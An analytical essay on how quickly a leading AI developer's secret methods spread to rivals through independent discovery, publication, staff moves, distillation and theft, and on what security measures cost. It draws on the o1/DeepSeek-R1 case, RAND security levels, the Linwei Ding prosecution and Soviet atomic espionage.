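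Most of the older methods were never secret. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the published innovations used in the ten largest documented language models of the time. Google's were the most widely adopted, yet OpenAI had done the largest known training run, for GPT-4. Google's lead in published research did not stop a rival from using the results on a larger scale. The study could not count unpublished innovations, so it does not show how much developers withheld.

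Buck expects secrecy to become more valuable if one company pulls clearly ahead by using AI in its own research. The company would then be under less pressure to release its best models, and outsiders would learn less about how they work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with less compute catch up, raises a similar possibility. The model assumes that everyone benefits from more efficient methods, but the paper concedes that this assumption might not hold if a leader keeps its improvements private, or if they suit only its own combination of models and hardware. In the second case, even full disclosure would leave the rival in the example with a gap of more than ten.

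### Data, staff, customers and capital

Secrecy protects data better than it protects a developer's other advantages besides methods and compute. A private collection of training material remains an advantage for as long as rivals lack a copy, and even developers of open-weight models keep their data mixtures secret. Ho suspects that better data, more than new algorithms, accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. But a rival that learns which data work may be able to buy or generate something similar. Secrecy is also not the only barrier, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which a poorer rival could not match even if it knew exactly what they bought.

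Secrecy does little to keep staff, who can take what they know to another employer. Pay and the chance to work with more compute probably do more to keep them. A competitor that knows who a developer's customers are still has to win them over.

Capital depends even less on secrecy, since investors usually want to know what they are paying for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. A developer that can persuade investors it is close to the frontier may therefore be able to raise enough money to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and the leader's secrets would then matter more.

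## Estimating how soon rivals find or copy a method without stealing it

A secret method helps the leader only until rivals have it too, and they can get it without stealing it. They may make the same discovery, work the method out from a product, read about it, or hire someone who knows it. They may also train on the leader's outputs, which gives them some of the benefit without the method itself. American developers dispute the legitimacy of this practice.

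Other industries give a rough idea of the timing. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. They got this information from suppliers, customers, patent applications, reverse engineering, staff who changed jobs and informal contact between engineers.

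Firms still rely heavily on secrecy. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. On average, managers considered secrecy effective for about 51% of their new products and about the same share of their new processes, compared with 35% and 23% for patents. These answers are compatible with Mansfield's because a year's head start can be very profitable, and a firm that knows how a competitor's product works may still be unable to make it.

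### Independent discovery and the number of rivals

Better security can't slow a rival that makes the same discovery independently, because that rival uses no information from the leader. How soon a rival makes the discovery depends on how many are searching and how quickly each is likely to succeed.

Suppose each of *n* rivals finds the method at a constant rate of *h* a year, independently of the others. The chance that a given rival has not found it after *t* years is e^(−ht), so the chance that none has is e^(−nht). This is the same as for a single rival with a rate of *nh*, so the mean wait for the first discovery is 1/(nh) years.

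If *h* is 0.5, a rival finds or copies the method after 24 months on average when the leader has one rival, and after about five months when it has five. The chance that the leader has the method to itself after a year is 61% with one rival and 8% with five. The average is 12 months with two strong rivals, the lower count for today's leading company, and six months with four.

But the first rival to find the method may not be the one that matters most. Each of the five still needs 24 months on average, and it would take about four and a half years for all of them to find it separately. If the first is a small company that keeps the method secret, the leader keeps its advantage over its strongest competitor, but if the first publishes, everyone has the method at once.

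The rate of 0.5 is only an illustration. A real rate would change over time, probably rising as experiments get cheaper and other discoveries supply missing pieces.

Rivals are also not independent if their researchers trained in the same places and read the same papers. If five rivals thought so alike that they would all make the discovery on the same day, the mean wait would still be 24 months, the same as for one rival. In a less extreme case, the five share an opinion of an idea, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Suppose each searches at a rate of 0.9 per year if they like the idea and 0.1 if they don't. The average rate is still 0.5, but the chance that the method stays exclusive for a year is 31%, compared with 8% for independent rivals.

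By contrast, rivals that share the leader's assumptions are more likely to try what it tried, which raises *h*. A leader is safest when it has few rivals and all of them have dismissed its approach.

Rivals search faster once they know that something is possible. A rival might divide its effort equally between four promising ideas, one of which is the leader's method. If it learns that this idea works, it can move all its researchers to it. If the rate of discovery is proportional to effort, *h* rises from 0.5 to 2, and the mean wait falls from 24 months to six. With five such rivals, the mean wait for the first discovery falls to about five weeks.

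Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. The effect is weaker if the leader reveals only a high score, because the rival knows that some method works but not which of its own four ideas to pursue. It may still decide to spend more on all of them.

### What a released product reveals

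OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own, DeepSeek-R1, about four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. Even so, DeepSeek, which had o1 as a working example to imitate, seems to have used much less compute for training than OpenAI did.

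Four months may overstate how long the method took to copy. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. But OpenAI had kept o1 secret for about ten months before announcing it, according to Buck and Anders, so about 14 months passed between OpenAI having the method and DeepSeek releasing a comparable model. That is close to Mansfield's averages, although he measured when information spread, not when rivals had a finished product.

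The contrast between ten months of secrecy and a few months of copying fits the idea that a demonstration raises *h*. But this is only one case, and some rivals may have been working on reasoning models before the announcement. DeepSeek may also have had more to work with than the idea and o1's ordinary answers when it built R1. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting round its controls to take o1's hidden reasoning.

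AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better-documented case. Google DeepMind presented it at the CASP14 prediction contest in late 2020 but explained only the broad design. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew which general kinds of component AlphaFold 2 used, but not its exact architecture, training objectives or training techniques. Google DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

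RoseTTAFold did not fully catch up with AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's reading of the published charts puts its score at 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ operations in training, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. More compute might have narrowed the gap, but Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient. The unpublished details therefore probably still gave AlphaFold 2 an advantage after seven months, though outsiders had achieved most of its accuracy without them.

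A developer can slow this kind of inference by revealing less. For example, OpenAI hid o1's detailed reasoning from users, though it could not hide the basic approach.

### Publication and staff who change employer

Rivals can learn from a paper how a system was designed and which settings made it work, which saves them expensive trial and error. In 2020 OpenAI published many of the training settings for its language model GPT-3, but not the code or the weights. EleutherAI, a group made up mostly of part-time contributors, began work on an open equivalent that December. It based its settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for its own at that scale.

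EleutherAI took until February 2022 to release GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters (learned numbers) as GPT-3. Meta released a full-sized equivalent in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Because OpenAI had published its method, both groups could skip some experiments, but they still had to write the code, collect the data and find the computing power.

The leader can stop publishing, but this may make recruitment harder because researchers want credit for their work. It can't stop rivals from publishing methods they discover themselves, though it can also use whatever they release. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

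Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that papers often leave out, such as how to fix a training run that is going wrong and which plausible ideas have already failed, which can keep the new employer from repeating those failures. This is hard to prevent in practice, even though former employees generally still have a duty not to disclose trade secrets. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

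The formula for independent discovery also gives a rough estimate of how soon someone who understands a method will move to a rival. Suppose 50 people understand the method and each has a 4% chance a year of moving to a rival. The mean wait until one of them moves is 1/(50 × 0.04), or half a year. If only ten people understand it, the mean wait is two and a half years. A developer can therefore keep a method to itself longer by telling fewer of its staff, but then fewer of them can use or improve it.

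Researchers who change companies can help the leader as well as its followers. Epoch AI notes that researchers move from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral AI, and the other way. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so less of their knowledge reaches Chinese companies. People who work in the same city can also exchange ideas without changing jobs, which probably helps companies around San Francisco more than their distant competitors.

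### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a rival sends the leader's model many questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This makes the rival's model behave more like the leader's, so distillation can shrink a lead even if the leader's training methods stay secret.

Records of a model's reasoning are especially useful because they contain the steps as well as the answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling them "the most valuable kind of data for this purpose".

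DeepSeek has shown how well the technique can work when a developer uses it on its own model. It used about 800,000 examples, roughly four billion tokens (words or parts of words), to pass R1's abilities to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI collected. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
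|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within three points of R1 on MATH and within ten on GPQA. It was also much smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them at a time. The smallest student did well on MATH but got only a third of the GPQA questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

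To match distillation, ordinary training needed several times as much compute on GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such large savings because they vary so much between tests, so it looks for evidence across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the process, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, which probably have several times as many parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small model does much worse on some benchmarks.

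Ho's guess that distillation might shrink a compute gap severalfold is based on these results, which mix savings in text with savings in model size. Even a threefold saving could make up for methods that were six months to a year out of date.

Distillation, or training on a model's outputs, doesn't replace the rest of a developer's work. A student model may do well on the tests its developer had in mind and poorly elsewhere. Reasoning also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so the rival must still build the systems to run it. But distillation is an ordinary technique, and Interconnects describes machine-generated data as arguably the most useful tool researchers have for day-to-day model improvement.

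### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the developers allegedly used resellers that spread requests across many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

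MiniMax may have benefited much more from Claude's outputs than DeepSeek did. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got only about 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, so Claude's outputs are unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's performance unless it chose them exceptionally well.

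A distiller can also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The reported scale has since grown. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that by September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) among those responsible. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

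If a later press report is correct, distillation can pass on capabilities within weeks. The Indian Express's *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* cites people with direct knowledge who say DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their latest models. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and DeepSeek launched its model about six weeks later, on 17 October. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented when the report appeared.

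Moonshot has denied an earlier accusation, made by American officials in July, that it distilled several American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. According to The Business Times, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable 5 became public only about two weeks before Kimi K3. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

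Xian's reply is good evidence that Moonshot did not build Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5. It doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic alleged in February, or a smaller amount of late training on Fable's outputs. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that a developer could collect such data in a few days.

China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the American claims as baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The ministry offered no evidence for its own accusation, but the American accusers have not published their server logs either. Anthropic says it identified the developers partly by matching technical data from requests to the public profiles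 of Moonshot's senior staff. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and no outsider has been able to check it fully.

Independent evidence is weak. Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and one reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much this proves. Models can overuse the same words and phrases for other reasons, such as similar training data.

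There is better evidence that distillation is common in China generally. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* covers a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Many of these documents describe researchers using American models to write answers or code for training smaller Chinese models. According to the report, distillation is not illegal, though it may break a supplier's terms of service, and American officials say some campaigns may amount to theft of intellectual property.

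### Blocking distillation or withholding the model

Anthropic claims in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The defences focus on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic restricts how reasoning records move between accounts, uses an automatic filter to block attempts to extract them, and bans or charges persistent offenders. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

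A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with about ten billion tokens, still more than DeepSeek needed for the Qwen models. A 99% cut would have left one billion. So a cut at the top of Anthropic's range would be a serious obstacle, but one at the bottom might not be. Most of the lost data would also be reasoning, so the remaining data would be less useful than you would expect from the token count.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of these defences. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even legitimate ones, and that several developers have had to rewrite software that uses Claude. The claim that the defences work is based on Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company does not know how long they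 will keep working.

Distillers can also switch to another company's model. Sources told reporters that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot moved again once OpenAI's models also became harder to copy. By early December many Chinese companies were turning to Google's newest models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

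If several companies sell models of similar quality, a leader that protects its own model from distillation mainly causes distillers to use a rival's model instead. Protection helps a leader more when it is far ahead, because distillers can't get the same capabilities from any other model.

Defences against distillation seem to have slowed some Chinese developers. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next large model, and a source told Reuters that better safeguards were partly to blame. Moonshot's work has slowed too. Both companies also face new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad, so their expected delays cannot all be attributed to the loss of distillation.

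A developer can keep rivals from querying or studying its model by not releasing it. If it also keeps quiet about the model, rivals get no proof that the method works. This removes two of the fastest ways for a method to spread, though rivals may still discover it independently and staff may still leave. The developer also gives up the revenue the model would have earned and what it would have learned from users, and a competitor that releases a good model may win those customers permanently.

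Selling only to approved customers costs less but also protects less. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos this way, yet Ruberry reports Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3, an earlier Zhipu model, rivals Mythos at hacking. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted these skills from leading American models. Zhipu may not have needed access to Mythos itself, because the public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable.

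## Judging whether methods can be protected from theft

A developer that withholds its best model still has to protect the methods behind it from theft, and methods are harder to guard than weights. The weights are one very large file, which a developer can keep on a few servers and ban from laptops. Methods are spread across code, design documents, chat messages, presentations and the memories of everyone who worked on them.

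Some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a few sentences. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the central idea of the Transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers see no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. A small change that makes training much cheaper is easier to smuggle out than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. A developer also cannot confine every method to a small team, because the engineers who run its training and products need many of them.

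### How thieves could reach a developer's methods

The RAND study relies heavily on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for five classes of adversary, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state spending up to $1 billion.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to a developer's methods, in nine broad classes:

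- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- getting around that system, for example through a badly configured server
- exploiting AI systems and the software they run on
- recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people
- intercepting data, network traffic or conversations
- entering buildings or handling equipment
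- attacking through suppliers

Of the 44 routes, 38 come from RAND's earlier study of how to protect weights. Five of the six new ones involve former staff, conversation, or somebody watching or listening. A glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal an idea, though it is almost useless for stealing a file of weights.

The experts were most worried about human routes to theft, which they rated as highly feasible for every class of adversary, including amateurs, because many of these routes depend on the defender's mistakes and need little skill. Staff may talk too freely at a conference, for instance, or answer a message from an impostor. Careless configuration is just as easy to exploit, and it led to Anthropic's leak about Claude Mythos in March 2026.

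A newer risk comes from developers' own AI tools, such as a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase and may reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

These ratings are opinions about what adversaries could do, and they don't show how often anyone has stolen a method. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The group was therefore better qualified to judge the threats than to judge how much the defences would slow research.

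### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each meant to stop one class of adversary. The levels are cumulative, so the table gives examples of what each one adds.

| Level | Adversary it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encryption, monitoring of important devices |
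| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, strict travel rules |
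| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated secure buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice and interfere little with work. Level 3 interferes more, though defence contractors already work in a similar way. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company runs and might require government help. The authors claim only that even a level 5 system could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

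The security level a leader needs depends on which rival it wants to keep out. Industrial espionage groups and disgruntled employees belong to the third class of adversary, so level 3 might be enough against a competing company acting alone. A leader that expects a foreign intelligence service to help its competitors needs level 4 or 5. It would have to start early, because secure buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange, and a method that stays useful for only a year could be obsolete before the building was ready.

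The experts disagreed about some of the stricter measures. Several from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded buildings and soundproof rooms were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. They also disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the lost productivity, though most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive.

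### Compartmentalization and its price

*Compartmentalization* means dividing sensitive information into separate groups and letting each employee see only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main way to protect methods from theft, because a thief who breaks into one compartment gets only part of what the company knows.

They illustrate it with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper training recipe. A researcher on the data team, Dr Chen, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the training team gives her a summary instead. At level 3, a researcher with access writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who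 works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and somebody hands it over at a designated place.

A spy who recruits Dr Chen at level 5 learns very little about the recipe. But if the summary omits the detail that would have given her a new idea, she will never see it.

Such losses can build up quickly. Suppose a developer has ten useful techniques, and some pairs work especially well together. A researcher who knows all ten can consider 45 pairs. If the developer divides the techniques between two compartments of five, each group can consider ten pairs, so no one can consider the other 25. With five compartments of two, no one can consider 40 of the pairs. Most pairs are probably useless, and a few senior people with full access could look for the good ones. But those people would be the obvious targets for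 a spy, and level 5 does not allow anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Strict security can also drive away a developer's staff. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the spies in the Manhattan Project, warns that measures against spying could push scientists out of conscientious projects. Those who stayed would not necessarily be the most trustworthy.

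Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much compartmentalization slows work. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes a 10% slowdown in Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series on advanced AI, but only for the sake of argument.

Even so, the figure helps in working out when security is worthwhile. Suppose a rival invents nothing and copies each of the leader's methods after six months, so the leader is six months ahead in methods. If stricter security slows the leader's research by 10% but delays copying to nine months, the lead is worth 8.1 months of progress at the old speed. With the same slowdown, the leader is better off as long as security raises the delay to at least 6.7 months.

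The leader gains nothing from stopping theft if its rival makes all its own discoveries, but it still gives up a tenth of its progress, or 1.2 months a year, and that loss accumulates. OpenAI and Anthropic are partly in this position with each other, because each does a lot of its own research. Each therefore has a commercial reason to tolerate weaker security than would best keep both companies' methods from Chinese developers.

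### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

In 2024, Aschenbrenner called this conflict a tragedy of the commons. He argued that the United States would gain if every American developer accepted the slowdown, even though no company would want to accept it alone.

Situational Awareness describes laboratories with almost no protection for their methods. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or internal barriers, and staff talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. He considered protecting methods more urgent than protecting weights, because GPT-4's weights would soon be out of date, while developers were already working on the methods that would produce much more powerful systems. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

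He believed that companies could protect these secrets, since perhaps only a few dozen people at a developer needed to know how to implement a given breakthrough, and the developer could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, where an employee could supposedly give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep their edge. The comparison only partly supports his view, because a trading firm doesn't sell its competitors access to a product they can study or train on.

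Aschenbrenner thought private efforts to protect methods would fail against a major state's intelligence service. He wanted isolated data centres, work in secure rooms, security clearances and help from the American government. These measures are much the same as those in RAND's two highest security levels.

His argument is weakest where he puts a value on the secrets. He wrote that keeping 90% of the speed of American research was clearly better than keeping none of the advantage. That is true, but the comparison assumes that rivals steal everything immediately without strict security and nothing with it. He also thought that secret methods could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency that RAND reports, a rival would have to be about two years behind in methods for the advantage to be tenfold, and about four years behind for it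 to be a hundredfold. A comparable Chinese model appeared about 14 months after OpenAI privately discovered its reasoning method, one of the most valuable secrets of recent years.

Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Leaks could explain why the gap is smaller than he expected, but better locks and background checks would not have stopped Chinese developers from imitating o1 or distilling American models.

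He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. This is hard to reconcile with the later accusations of distillation, because Chinese developers with complete access to Anthropic's code and research would have had less reason to collect millions of Claude's answers through fake accounts. Chinese intelligence may still have stolen a lot and shared little of it with companies.

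### What court cases reveal about security in practice

Developers' security was poor by Aschenbrenner's standards. He reported that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI laboratory, admitted in its safety framework that it was at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more optimistic about 2026. They suggest that most frontier developers might already have the protections of RAND's lower security levels, but this is an impression, and they did not inspect any company.

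The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, gives a more detailed picture of one company, though from 2022 and 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to the indictment, he moved confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

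Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding also founded a company in China in 2023 to develop systems for training large AI models. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identity card at Google so that Ding would appear to be at work.

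At the former engineer's trial, the defence argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could see many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway, but if the defence was right about access, Google had not restricted those documents very tightly. RAND's level 3 includes monitoring for unusual behaviour and for data leaving the network, which might have caught someone who uploaded files for a year.

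In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

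The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing in September, Chhabria called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, it is more worrying for Google, because a feeble, disorganized effort was enough to take the files.

Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, which was above the standard range of zero to six months but far below the ten-year maximum for each count. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

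The case is better evidence of how files leave a company than of how useful they are to a rival. Ding took information about chips, networking and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. A developer would use this information to build a data centre rather than to design a model. The defence also argued that there was no evidence he had used any of it commercially.

Companies have had less success in court when the alleged leak came through a new recruit. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* describes a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers to obtain source code and other secrets. The suit centred on Xuechen Li, who allegedly revealed confidential information while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin ruled that asking a candidate about past work did not amount to inducing him to disclose secrets.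 She also found that xAI had not alleged that its former staff used stolen information at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) dates the dismissal to 15 June, and xAI may not file the claims again. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

Lawyers nevertheless say that AI companies are increasingly turning to trade secret suits, partly because AI technology has little other legal protection, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Apple and OpenAI are now suing each other, though over consumer devices rather than AI methods. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports OpenAI's unproven claim that an employee learned about an unreleased device and future hardware plans during six months at the company, then returned to Apple. If the claim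 is true, a recent recruit could see plans that a stricter company would have shown to very few people.

A lawsuit can punish a thief and may deter others, but it can't make a competitor forget what it has learned. Theft is also much harder to prove when an engineer remembers a method than when someone copies files, because copying leaves records that a prosecutor can show to a jury.

### How the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb

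These cases don't show how much a stolen method speeds up a rival. The atomic bomb is a more informative case, because historians know a good deal about what the Soviet Union obtained and when it built a bomb of its own.

The United States gave away some of the information itself. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the historian Michael Gordin's account of how the Soviet Union used the report. It revealed the scale of the American effort and gave clues about which approaches might work and, through its omissions, which probably would not. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems in separating uranium and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers who joined the programme.

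Some American officials supported publishing an official account of the atomic bomb project because they believed that a democracy should tell its citizens about such a weapon. Others thought that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. A single account also set limits on what former project staff could discuss. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought that the important secrets were the most technical ones, which the report left out. His critics thought that even a general outline would save the Soviet Union a lot of time, and Gordin judges that they were "more right than wrong".

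Spies filled in many of the missing details. They supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plans for a uranium plant and information on separation methods. Most importantly, two spies independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first test. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not an American trick.

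The stolen design also undermined a second American defence, control of uranium ore. The United States and its allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore, which made the simpler type of uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The Soviet Union's own ore was poorer but good enough for making plutonium, so the plutonium design let it get around the shortage. Stolen AI methods could weaken American limits on chip exports in the same way.

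The Manhattan Project's defences against spies failed partly because it needed every good scientist it could find. Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies, had been a Communist activist in Germany. The other, Ted Hall, was a 19-year-old physicist who approached the Soviets himself because he wanted to prevent an American monopoly. Several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about catching them. British and American intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet messages. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that year, ending an American monopoly of 49 months.

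*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which relies on several historians, concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet nuclear programme but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. The gain in speed was therefore slight, though it may still have mattered strategically. Even with stolen documents, Soviet workers and engineers had to produce the nuclear material, which had taken most of the Manhattan Project's effort.

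A more exact estimate is hard to make because the different kinds of help overlapped. The Smyth Report was more useful to readers who also had the spies' documents. Stalin also chose to copy the American route as closely as possible, because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. The first Soviet bomb therefore doesn't show how soon Soviet scientists would have built one of their own design.

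### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI methods go out of date much faster than bomb designs. A bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1949, but if AI methods improve threefold a year, a developer using four-year-old methods needs 81 times as much compute as one using current methods. A spy stealing AI methods therefore has to keep stealing. A leading developer can stay ahead after losing one secret if it stops the spy before the next theft, whereas the theft of a single bomb design could end the United States' nuclear monopoly.

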